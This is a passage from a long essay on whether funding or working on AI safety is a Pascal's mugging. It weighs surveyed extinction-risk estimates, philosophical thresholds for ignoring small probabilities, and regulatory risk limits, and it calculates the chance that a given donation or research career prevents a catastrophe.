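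The sample may be biased in either direction. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, but AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they appeared.

Answers also vary widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the same question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. He suspects that the models largely repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys, so their agreement shouldn't make anyone more confident in the figure.

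The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives lower probabilities for a different event. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered separately for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

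| AI progress by 2030 | Median risk by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures include disasters that would leave seven billion people alive, so the chance of extinction must be lower. But they leave out a future in which AI takes control permanently and kills few people, which the AI Impacts question does include.

The lowest estimates come mainly from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about near-term events. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, or about 1 in 830. Even the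 sceptics' estimate is slightly above the 0.1% that Kosonen would not ignore.

Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The superforecasters have the better record, but they earned it on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting the end of humanity. Superforecasters also take some dangers from AI seriously. In the 2026 survey, they gave a median chance of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62%.

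Several well-known researchers have recently given figures of their own:

- Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" in remarks quoted in the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it.
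- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, a level he described as "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without naming a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

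These people are not a random sample. Nanda and Irving gave their figures in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented among them, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania.

Other people hold strong views but don't give a number. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI risk council, says in *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (CityNews, 2026) that the arguments for doom "don't really hold water". We can't tell whether he would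 put the risk at 1% or at one in a billion, and only the second would much support the Low Risks Argument.

It helps to check what counts as a catastrophe before quoting a figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe are a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Humanity has survived many disasters of that size, so the finding is less dire than it sounds next to the figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's table.

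The Low Risks Argument succeeds against AI safety only for someone who is much more sceptical than the sceptics in the institute's study, or who sets the threshold for ignoring probabilities higher than about 1 in 830. Both positions are possible, but few people who have studied the question hold the first, and the second would mean ignoring many ordinary dangers.

### God's coin and the stranger

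AI safety work can survive this argument and still fall below a threshold on the probability of making a difference. Thornley illustrates this with a story in which God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. In a dark alley, a stranger offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. You are almost sure he is lying, but so many people's fates depend on the coin that the expected value favours paying. You object that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, and the stranger replies that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

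Thornley thinks this reply would persuade nobody, and the arithmetic supports him. Let the chance that the stranger has the power he claims be 1 in 10 quadrillion, the figure Bostrom's Pascal used. Paying him makes a difference only if he is honest and the coin would otherwise have landed tails:

1/2 × 1/10,000,000,000,000,000 = 1 in 20 quadrillion.

If God used a coin that always landed tails, the baseline risk would rise to 100% and your chance of making a difference would become 1 in 10 quadrillion. That only doubles the value of the stranger's offer, because changing the coin doesn't make the stranger any more credible.

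The supernatural setting doesn't seem essential. One commenter suggested replacing God with an asteroid that has an even chance of hitting Earth, and accepted that a stranger who offered to deflect it in exchange for someone's wallet would still be a mugger. AI safety researchers can offer more evidence than this stranger, since people can inspect their work and check some of its results. But that evidence is about the effect of the work, which is what Thornley says we need to estimate.

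Thornley thinks one person's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to matter, so he does not conclude that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. His reasons include that the outcome is still open and that most of his readers are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. This is weaker than his argument about the coin. A chain of four acquaintances connects almost everybody to the powerful, so it can't give each of them much influence. If each person in the chain had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, a message would get through four steps once in 100 million attempts. Thornley gives no figure of his own, although a reader asked for one and it is central to the dispute.

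### When the question is what a government should do

A commenter on Thornley's post defended the people he criticises for saying that AI safety can't be a Pascal's mugging because the risk is high. According to the commenter, they are usually talking about what society or the United States should do, not about whether a particular person should change careers. The sceptic they have in mind accepts that strong measures would reduce the danger but has heard much more about the enormous stakes than about the size of the risk, so evidence of a high risk fully answers the objection.

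Thornley agreed. Concluding from a high risk that a contribution is worthwhile requires the premise that, if the risk is high, whoever is contributing has a good chance of averting it. He considers this premise safe enough to assume for the world or the US government, but far too doubtful to leave unstated for an individual.

Suppose a set of national laws would remove a tenth of the baseline risk. At a 10% baseline, the laws have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which almost no threshold would exclude. At 0.1%, their chance is 1 in 10,000, which some thresholds might exclude. The level of risk can therefore determine whether a legislature's chance of preventing a catastrophe is large enough to count, but not whether a donor's is when the gift removes only one ten-millionth of the risk.

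The commenter who raised this reply thinks that governments can greatly reduce the risk, but admitted that even this safe premise isn't beyond doubt. Someone who believes that powerful AI is coming whatever any government does, and that nobody will be able to control it, would reject the premise for governments too. A donor might argue that if the government's effort is worthwhile, her small share of a similar effort must be as well, but that step depends on whether she may reason as a member of a group.

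### How much a higher risk adds to one person's chance

The conservative model of the $10,000 gift has it removing one ten-millionth of whatever risk exists. The donor's chance is then proportional to the baseline risk:

| Baseline risk | Who gives this figure | Chance for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.12% | Sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study | 1 in 8.3 billion |
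| 10% | Median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey | 1 in 100 million |
| 20% | Worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's study | 1 in 50 million |
| 50% | Irving | 1 in 20 million |
| 100% | Certain catastrophe | 1 in 10 million |

Raising the estimated risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% multiplies her chance by 100. Because no risk can exceed 100%, a donor who already accepts 10% can gain at most another factor of ten, which would make the total increase over the original estimate a factor of 1,000.

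The donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe can never be larger than the share of the risk she removes, so if that share is below her threshold, the gift fails however high the risk is. The $10,000 gift fails a threshold of 1 in a million even if catastrophe is certain, and it passes a threshold of 1 in a trillion even if the risk is only 0.1%. The baseline risk changes the answer only for thresholds between 1 in 10 billion and 1 in 10 million. The donor with $10 million removes a thousand times as much of the risk, so her range is 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000.

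The table also assumes that a gift removes the same share of the risk at every level of risk, which is hard to believe when the risk is very high. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe probably thinks many things would have to go right to avoid it. A gift that makes one of them slightly more likely will rarely be enough to prevent the catastrophe.

A model based on odds allows for this. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, the odds are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Suppose that safety work lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount *d*, whatever the starting point. The slope of the log-odds is 1 ÷ [*p*(1 − *p*)], which means that a small change *d* lowers the probability by about

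*p*(1 − *p*)*d*.

The expression *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 50%, where it equals 0.25. At both 0.1% and 99.9% it is about 0.001. Setting *d* at one ten-millionth makes this model agree with the proportional one when the risk is small:

| Baseline risk | Chance if the gift removes a fixed share | Chance if the gift shifts the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
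| 10% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 110 million |
| 50% | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 40 million |
| 90% | 1 in 11 million | 1 in 110 million |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The two columns nearly agree up to a risk of 10%, so the choice between them matters little to someone who accepts the survey median. At 99.9% they differ by a factor of 1,000. In the log-odds model, someone almost certain of catastrophe has as little chance of making a difference as someone almost certain of safety.

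We can see the same pattern in a much larger effort that halves the odds of catastrophe. It reduces a 50% risk to 33%, a fall of 17 percentage points. A risk of 0.1% falls to 0.05%, and a risk of 99.9% falls only to 99.8%. (The formula is an approximation for small changes, and for an effort this large one should work with the odds directly.)

Either model could be wrong. The price that funders quoted for removing 0.01 percentage points of risk suggests a third possibility, in which a given sum removes about the same number of points whatever the baseline risk. The donor should ask why the risk is as high as she thinks. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. One person expects catastrophe in ten of them and thinks good safety research could prevent all ten. Another expects it in 90 but thinks research could prevent only five, because in the other 85, companies build systems that no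 known method can control. The second person thinks catastrophe is nine times as likely, but gives a donation to research half the chance of preventing it.

A pessimist of the second kind may still find other work with a better chance of success. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, as the International Business Times reports. On that view, paying for slightly better methods achieves very little, but persuading governments to stop the companies might achieve a lot. Williams's 70% is also conditional, since it assumes a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. That makes it more useful to a donor than an unconditional 70%, because it suggests that either measure could lower the risk.

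### What a high risk does to the stakes

So far the baseline risk has affected only the donor's chance. It also changes how much of the future she has to count for the gift to be worthwhile. If the gift removes one ten-millionth of the risk and a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, its expected value is

baseline risk × 1/10,000,000 × 8 billion = baseline risk × 800 lives.

In the earlier results, the gift saves an expected 0.8 lives if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, and 80 if it is 10%. It matches the malaria nets, at two lives, when the risk is 0.25%. A donor who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% therefore has to count later generations to justify the gift, but one who accepts the median from the AI Impacts survey does not.

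The figure of 80 lives assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone. If it kills a tenth of humanity, the gift is worth 8 lives. If the gift, when it makes a difference, is only 60% likely to help and otherwise does equal harm, the 80 becomes 16. The nets may also save more years per person, because malaria mostly kills young children. If each child gains 60 years and the average person alive today would gain 40, the gift saves about 3,200 years of life and the nets save 120, a ratio of 27 instead of 40. At a 10% risk, the gift stays ahead after any one of these corrections. All three together bring it roughly level with the nets, at 64 years of life against 120.

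Counting only living people also removes one of the most troubling features of Pascal's mugging, the mugger's ability to make up for a smaller probability by promising more happy days. Nobody can enlarge the present population in the same way, so the break-even chance stays at 1 in 4 billion.

A high risk therefore gives the donor a strong case that doesn't depend on the distant future. But a rule that ignores any personal chance of making a difference below 1 in a million would still count the 80 lives she could expect to save as zero, as it would the 800 she could expect to save if the catastrophe were certain.

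### Whether a high risk shortens the future

Longtermists do count later generations, and for them a high risk has a cost. If humanity faces a high risk in every century, it probably won't last long, so preventing one catastrophe saves less. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this argument in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he takes from Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction from any cause, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

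*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards. The gain is

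*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one extra century. If the risk is 10%, the donor has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving ten centuries of value. If it is 0.1%, the donor has a 1 in 10 billion chance of saving 1,000 centuries. Both chances are worth one ten-millionth of a century in expectation.

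That may still be a good return on $10,000. If a century contains roughly 10 billion lifetimes, one ten-millionth of it is 1,000 lifetimes. Most of those would belong to people not yet born, though, and some philosophers value their lives less than the lives of people who already exist. Thorstad argues against the stronger claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. In his example, an act that removes one trillionth of this century's risk is worth one trillionth of a century, which may be less than the value of lifting several people out of poverty.

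He then changes the model's assumptions in two ways to see whether pessimists can recover the larger numbers, but in both versions higher risk makes the work less valuable. In the first, each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times the present one. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth *fv*/*r*, so a 10% relative reduction is worth half a century at a risk of 20% and 50 centuries at a risk of 0.2%. In the second, an act lowers the risk in every future century by a tenth, and its value at a 20% risk is only five-ninths of a century.

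The cancellation holds for someone who maximises expected value, but not for someone who ignores her own chance of making a difference when it falls below a threshold. If the threshold is 1 in a billion, a donor who thinks the risk is 0.1% ignores the gift, however long the future might be. A donor who thinks the risk is 10% can count the full 1,000 lifetimes because her chance is above the threshold, even though the higher risk means she expects a shorter future.

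The main reply to Thorstad is that the danger may be temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and traces it to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, new technology has given humanity the means to destroy itself, but if people learn to manage it, the risk will fall and stay low. Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 10,000 more. Removing one ten-millionth of the present risk is then worth about a million lifetimes, instead of the 1,000 it would be worth if the risk stayed at 10%. Under these assumptions, a higher risk today makes the gift more valuable, as most people would expect.

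The reply holds only if the dangerous period is short. If a 10% risk per century lasts for twenty centuries, humanity has only about a 14% chance of surviving the nineteen after this one, and most of the gain disappears. The later risk also has to be very low. If it is 1% per century instead of 0.01%, the million lifetimes fall to about 10,000. Learning to control AI would not be enough if some other technology then brought a similar danger every few centuries. Thorstad considers the hypothesis poorly supported. A donor who agrees with him has to give up the enormous numbers, but can still count the 80 lives among people alive today, which don't depend on how long humanity lasts.

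## Choosing the threshold and comparing contributions with it

The donor estimates that a $10,000 gift gives her between a 1 in 10 billion and a 1 in 14 million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that a career in research would give her between a 1 in 17 million and a 1 in 20,000 chance. Someone who ignores small probabilities would count either chance only if it were above some threshold. The best-known proposals for that threshold run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 quadrillion. That range is far wider than the one her estimates cover, so her choice of threshold can easily determine whether either contribution counts.

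### Buffon, Condorcet and Monton

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon proposed that we can be "morally certain" something won't happen if its probability is no more than 1 in 10,000. Kosonen explains that this was the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people usually ignore.

The figure reflects the death rates of Buffon's time. A daily risk of 1 in 10,000 comes to about 3.6% a year, and in a country where men of 56 die at a fifth of that rate, the same reasoning gives a threshold of 1 in 50,000. The figure also depends on his choice of a day as the period. The same man had about a 1 in 1,400 chance of dying within the week and a 1 in 240,000 chance within the hour, and he probably didn't worry much about either. So Buffon gives good evidence that people live comfortably with risks of roughly this size, but little reason to pick 1 in 10,000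 over nearby values.

A man of 47 is more likely to die in the next 24 hours than a man of 37. In 1785, the mathematician Condorcet put the difference at 1 in 144,768 and thought it would worry nobody. His threshold is about 14 times lower than Buffon's, and it measures the difference between two risks rather than a man's whole risk of dying. That is closer to the donor's situation, since her gift changes a risk that exists anyway.

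But people can give a risk some weight without worrying about it. Over a year, Condorcet's difference grows to about 1 in 400, and an insurer who ignored it would charge the older man too little.

The lowest of the three thresholds comes from the philosopher Bradley Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility would very probably end up needlessly poor and close to death in cases like the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging. He concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. His own threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats a run of at least 50 tails from a fair coin as something that will not happen. This round figure lies between the probabilities of 50 tails in a row (1 in 1.1 quadrillion) and 51 (1 in 2.3 quadrillion). Someone who flipped a coin once a second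 would wait about 71 million years, on average, for a run of 50 tails.

The philosopher Mitchell Barrington lists about twenty proposals for discounting tiny probabilities, including ones by the mathematicians d'Alembert in 1761 and Émile Borel in 1962. But supporters of the idea have not agreed on a threshold, and Buffon's is 200 billion times Monton's.

### How little the old puzzles settle

We could try to choose a threshold using the puzzles that led people to want one. In the standard St. Petersburg game, each possible flip adds one dollar to the expected value. If we drop every prize whose individual probability is below the threshold, the game is worth about one dollar for each remaining flip.

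| Threshold | Last flip that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13th | $13 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17th | $17 |
| 1 in a million | 19th | $19 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 50th | $50 |

Fifty dollars is a lot to pay for a game that returns $4 or less three times out of four, but it is far better than an unlimited price. Changing the threshold by a factor of 200 billion changes the price only from $13 to $50, so the game does little to help us choose a threshold. Bostrom's mugging doesn't help much either, because his Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. That is below all four thresholds, so Pascal keeps his wallet in every case.

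The thresholds do give different answers in another mugging, which the philosopher Martin Smith describes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*. A stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike unless Smith hands over his wallet. Smith doesn't believe him, but supposes that the probability that the threat is real might still be one in a billion. With several billion lives at stake, keeping the wallet would then lead to several deaths in expectation. Anyone who uses Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold can still ignore the threat, but someone who uses Monton's can't unless they think the stranger's claim is at least two million times less likely than Smith supposed.

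A threshold must therefore be above one in a billion to exclude the stranger's case. If it is just above that level, the donor's $10,000 gift counts if its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 100 million, the estimate for a 10% baseline risk, but not if it is 1 in 10 billion, the estimate for a 0.1% baseline risk. A threshold could exclude the stranger and keep the donor in the first case, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because Smith's one in a billion is only an illustration, and he mentions that 1 in 10 billion or 1 in 100 billion might be more realistic.

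### Whether there is a correct threshold

According to Kosonen, Monton considers the threshold "subjective within reason". Monton would call a threshold of 1/2 irrational and an astronomically small one unreasonable, but he thinks rationality does not single out any number in between. Kosonen also finds it implausible that rationality requires one particular threshold.

On this view, two donors can agree on all the facts and values and still rightly make different choices. Suppose both believe that giving $10,000 to AI safety has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. One uses a threshold of one in a million and buys malaria nets instead. The other uses Monton's lower threshold and gives to AI safety. Whether such a gift counts therefore depends on the donor's threshold. That may be acceptable when people spend their own money, but it is more awkward for a foundation's trustees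 or a legislature, who must choose one threshold on behalf of people who have many different ones.

The threshold may also be vague, an idea Kosonen takes from the philosophers Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson. Just as no exact number of hairs separates a bald man from one who isn't bald, there may be no exact probability at which a chance becomes negligible. A donor could then use a band, say from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, ignoring chances below it and counting those above it. All the estimates for her $10,000 gift are below this band. A research career is below it on the most cautious estimate, above it on the most hopeful one, and inside it on several others.

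A vague threshold looks less arbitrary than a precise one, but the researcher still won't know what to do about a chance inside the band. She can check whether she would make the same decision with the threshold at either end of the band. If not, she has to decide on other grounds, such as how much she would enjoy the work.

Monton holds that we should ignore a chance that is below the threshold. Smith defines a negligible risk as one that a person *may* ignore, and leaves open whether it is also rational to take it into account. If we may ignore small chances but don't have to, the $10,000 donor whose chance of making a difference is below her threshold does nothing wrong by giving to AI safety. A critic could use such a threshold to defend people who don't give, but not to show that those who do are irrational.

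### Negligible risks in law and aviation

Smith traces the term "de minimis risk", a risk small enough to ignore, to risk management, which borrowed it from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Regulators have to set a number for "small enough", so their practice is a natural place to look for a threshold.

In 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the outside of the body. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals, but a panel of government scientists calculated that a user's lifetime risk of cancer was at most 1 in 19 billion for the orange dye and 1 in 9 million for the red one. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk", and indicated that it would generally treat any lifetime risk below one in a million as negligible.

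But a 1960 law barred any colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals from the approved list. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on them in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, they cited two activities that carry a one-in-a-million lifetime risk: eating a peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, every 250 days, and spending 1,000 minutes a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington.

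The court nevertheless ruled, "with some reluctance", that the law had no exception for negligible risks. For other hazards, Congress had told the FDA to weigh factors such as how much of an additive people would be exposed to. For cancer, it had written a flat ban, after the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, testified that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose. The judges saw that the ban could backfire, because a company that couldn't use a dye with a 1 in 20 million risk of cancer might switch to one with a 1 in 10 million risk of a different kind of poisoning.

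The court was interpreting what Congress had written, so its decision does not settle whether one in a million is a sensible threshold. Its explanation of why the law ignores trifles is more useful to the donor. One reason is to save officials' time. The judges gave this little weight here because the FDA had already tested the dyes and calculated the risks. Similarly, a donor can save time by not estimating remote possibilities, but once she has worked out that her chance is 1 in 100 million, she saves none by treating it as zero. The other reason is to avoid burdens that achieve little or nothing. How much a donation achieves depends on the stakes as well as the probability, and her 1 in 100 million chance is still worth 80 lives in expectation.

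Aviation uses much lower numbers. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that one of them comes from the overall aim of having less than one accident caused by an aircraft's systems in 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can have at most a hundredth of that risk, or one in a billion per hour. European guidance reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2024) describes "extremely improbable" failures as those not expected in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. For example, 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total, so a failure at the limit of one in a billion per hour would have about a 9% chance of ever happening in that fleet.

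A passenger would probably ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, but an engineer who found a single failure with that probability per hour would have to redesign the part, because that failure alone would use up the risk allowed for the whole aircraft.

### Why a limit on harm is not a threshold for doing good

The FDA and the aviation authorities set these limits to decide how much danger companies may impose on other people. A company may go ahead if the risk is below the limit, but that doesn't mean lowering the risk further would be worthless. If a manufacturer could remove the 1 in 19 billion risk from its lipstick at no cost, it would have a reason to do so. So we can't use these limits to dismiss a donor's small chance of preventing a catastrophe.

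The FDA's limit also applies to one person's risk of cancer. If 200 million people use a product that gives each of them a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, we should expect about 200 cases. The corresponding figure for the orange dye is about one hundredth of a case. A donor with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. The amounts of good and harm in these examples differ greatly, even though the probability in the first and last is the same.

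Aviation regulators go further and require worse failures to be rarer, as the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out. If we copied that practice, we would use a much lower threshold for human extinction than for a single death. Monton's rule uses one threshold whatever the stakes, so someone who defends a fixed threshold by pointing to regulators is relying on a practice that works quite differently.

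The thresholds are also in different units, because the FDA counts risk per lifetime and the aviation authorities count it per hour of flight. A risk of one in a billion per hour becomes one in a million over 1,000 hours. The donor gives once, and she can't tell from either practice which of these numbers to use.

### The argument from safety engineering

Gregory Lewis uses some of the same examples in *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, but he argues from what people ordinarily do rather than from a regulator's limit. He points out that people regularly work to reduce risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and that we call this prudent. If nobody thinks these people are being foolish, a small probability alone can't be what makes Pascal's decision to pay the mugger foolish.

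Lewis's main example is engine failure on airliners. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and he estimates that this causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still give their aircraft a spare engine, train pilots in simulators, and have them plan for an engine failure before every take-off. Buildings are similar, with perhaps one collapse per million years of use. Lewis puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century, and thinks most people are glad that astronomers look for such asteroids.

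The argument is stronger than a comparison of baseline risks suggests, because each person's contribution to safety is even smaller than the baseline risk. Suppose that skipping the pre-flight plan would raise the chance of a fatal crash from one in a million to 1.1 in a million. A pilot who makes the plan has a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a crash on that flight, and we would still think badly of a pilot who didn't bother. Lewis describes safety engineering as deliberately unheroic. A system that needs one person to prevent a disaster was badly designed, and a good inspector only makes an unlikely disaster slightly less likely. He hopes that work on existential risk could become like this.

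A defender of thresholds can reply that the risk adds up over a pilot's thousands of flights. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly explains wearing a seat belt by the roughly 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car crash. A pilot also has a duty to the passengers, and the plan takes only a few minutes, whereas the donor gives up two lives that the nets would almost surely have saved. Lewis allows that some of these precautions may be excessive and that society may spend too much on air safety. But he thinks we would discover this by comparing costs with expected benefits, not by ruling out small probabilities from the start.

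Lewis claims only that the worry about muggings is out of place for probabilities of one in a million or more. He accepts that something different may be needed at 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>, and 1 in 10 billion, the conservative estimate for the $10,000 gift, seems "reasonably pascalian" to him. His argument therefore supports the case for counting the researcher's and the very large donor's contributions much more than the small donor's. He also doesn't propose one in a million as a discounting threshold, since he never says that we should treat everything below it as zero.

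### The smallest donation that reaches each threshold

We can now work out how much a person would have to give to reach each threshold, if she counts only her own chance of making a difference. As in the conservative estimates, $1 billion removes 1% of the baseline risk. If every dollar is equally effective, it would take $100 billion to remove all of it, so

smallest donation = $100 billion × threshold ÷ baseline risk.

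With Buffon's threshold and a 10% risk, for example, this is $100 billion × 0.0001 ÷ 0.1 = $100 million. The table includes 1 in a million because it is a round number that both the FDA and Lewis use, and 1 in 10 billion because Lewis gives it as an example of a Pascalian probability.

| Threshold | Smallest donation at 0.1% risk | Smallest donation at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $10 billion | $100 million |
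| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | About $690 million | About $6.9 million |
| 1 in a million | $100 million | $1 million |
| 1 in 10 billion | $10,000 | $100 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 5 cents | A twentieth of a cent |

The $10,000 donor falls far short of one in a million. Even if the baseline risk is 10%, she would need to give a hundred times as much to reach it, or believe that $1 billion removes the entire risk. The $10 million donor reaches both Condorcet's threshold and one in a million if the baseline risk is 10%, but neither if it is 0.1%.

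Only governments and the largest foundations could reach Buffon's threshold, which equals 0.01 percentage points of risk. EA Forum readers who were asked to price that amount suggested $100 million and $1 billion. The $10 billion in the first row is probably too low, because it assumes that the last dollar achieves as much as the first. Nicolaus Bernoulli's threshold of 1 in 32, which he used to value Cramer's coin game, would require $31 billion at a 10% risk. At a 0.1% risk, no sum would be enough, because eliminating the risk would improve the chance of survival by only 1 in 1,000.

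Monton's threshold excludes almost nobody's contribution. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a sceptic who thinks $10,000 has only a 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> chance of preventing a catastrophe, and even that probability is twice the threshold. Critics who reject small gifts to AI safety because the odds are too long therefore cannot rely on Monton's defence of ignoring small probabilities, the most detailed modern one, at least with the threshold he prefers.

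If a gift reaches a threshold, the donor may then compare its expected value with that of the alternatives, which may still be better. At a 0.1% risk, the $10,000 gift easily reaches Monton's threshold, but the nets still have a higher expected value unless she also counts future generations.

### More optimistic estimates

The table changes if we use the formula for problems of unknown difficulty, again with a 10% chance that the work decides the outcome.

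| Threshold | Field reaches $10 billion | Field reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $140 million | $14 million |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | $9.5 million | $950,000 |
| 1 in a million | $1.4 million | $140,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | $140 | $14 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Under a tenth of a cent | Under a hundredth of a cent |

If the field spends $1 billion, the donations needed are about a seventh of those in the 10% column of the earlier table. If it spends $10 billion, they are about 40% larger than in that column, so the more optimistic formula does not reduce the amount needed in a large field. Even in the most favourable case, the $10,000 donor would have to give 14 times as much to reach a probability of one in a million.

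The possibility of doing harm raises all these amounts. Suppose a donor thinks her gift, if it matters at all, is 60% likely to help and 40% likely to do harm. For its net effect to reach her threshold, she must give five times as much, or $5 million instead of the $1 million in the earlier table.

### Where a research career falls

A career is worth about $6 million in these calculations, so it has a much higher chance of making a difference than a $10,000 gift. The different models' estimates, collected in the table, are all above Monton's threshold and below Buffon's.

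| Assumptions | Chance for one career | Reaches Condorcet's threshold | Reaches one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% risk, $1 billion removes 1% of it | 1 in 17 million | No | No |
| Unknown difficulty, field reaches $10 billion | 1 in 230,000 | No | Yes |
| 10% risk, $1 billion removes 1% of it | 1 in 170,000 | No | Yes |
| Microdooms post, linear growth | 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Unknown difficulty, field reaches $1 billion | 1 in 23,000 | Yes | Yes |
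| Microdooms post, diminishing returns | 1 in 20,000 | Yes | Yes |

Unless the baseline risk is very low, a researcher's career has a better than one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. Lewis thinks the charge of Pascal's mugging is a mistake for probabilities in that range.

The last row assumes a workforce of 350. In the same model, a new researcher's probability falls below Condorcet's threshold once about 2,500 people work on AI safety, and below one in a million at about 17,000. She would have reached Buffon's threshold only if she had joined when there were fewer than about 170. Someone who adopts a threshold may therefore have to accept that a career worth choosing ten years ago counts for nothing now, even though the danger is the same and the work is just as good.

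### Picking a threshold to fit the verdict

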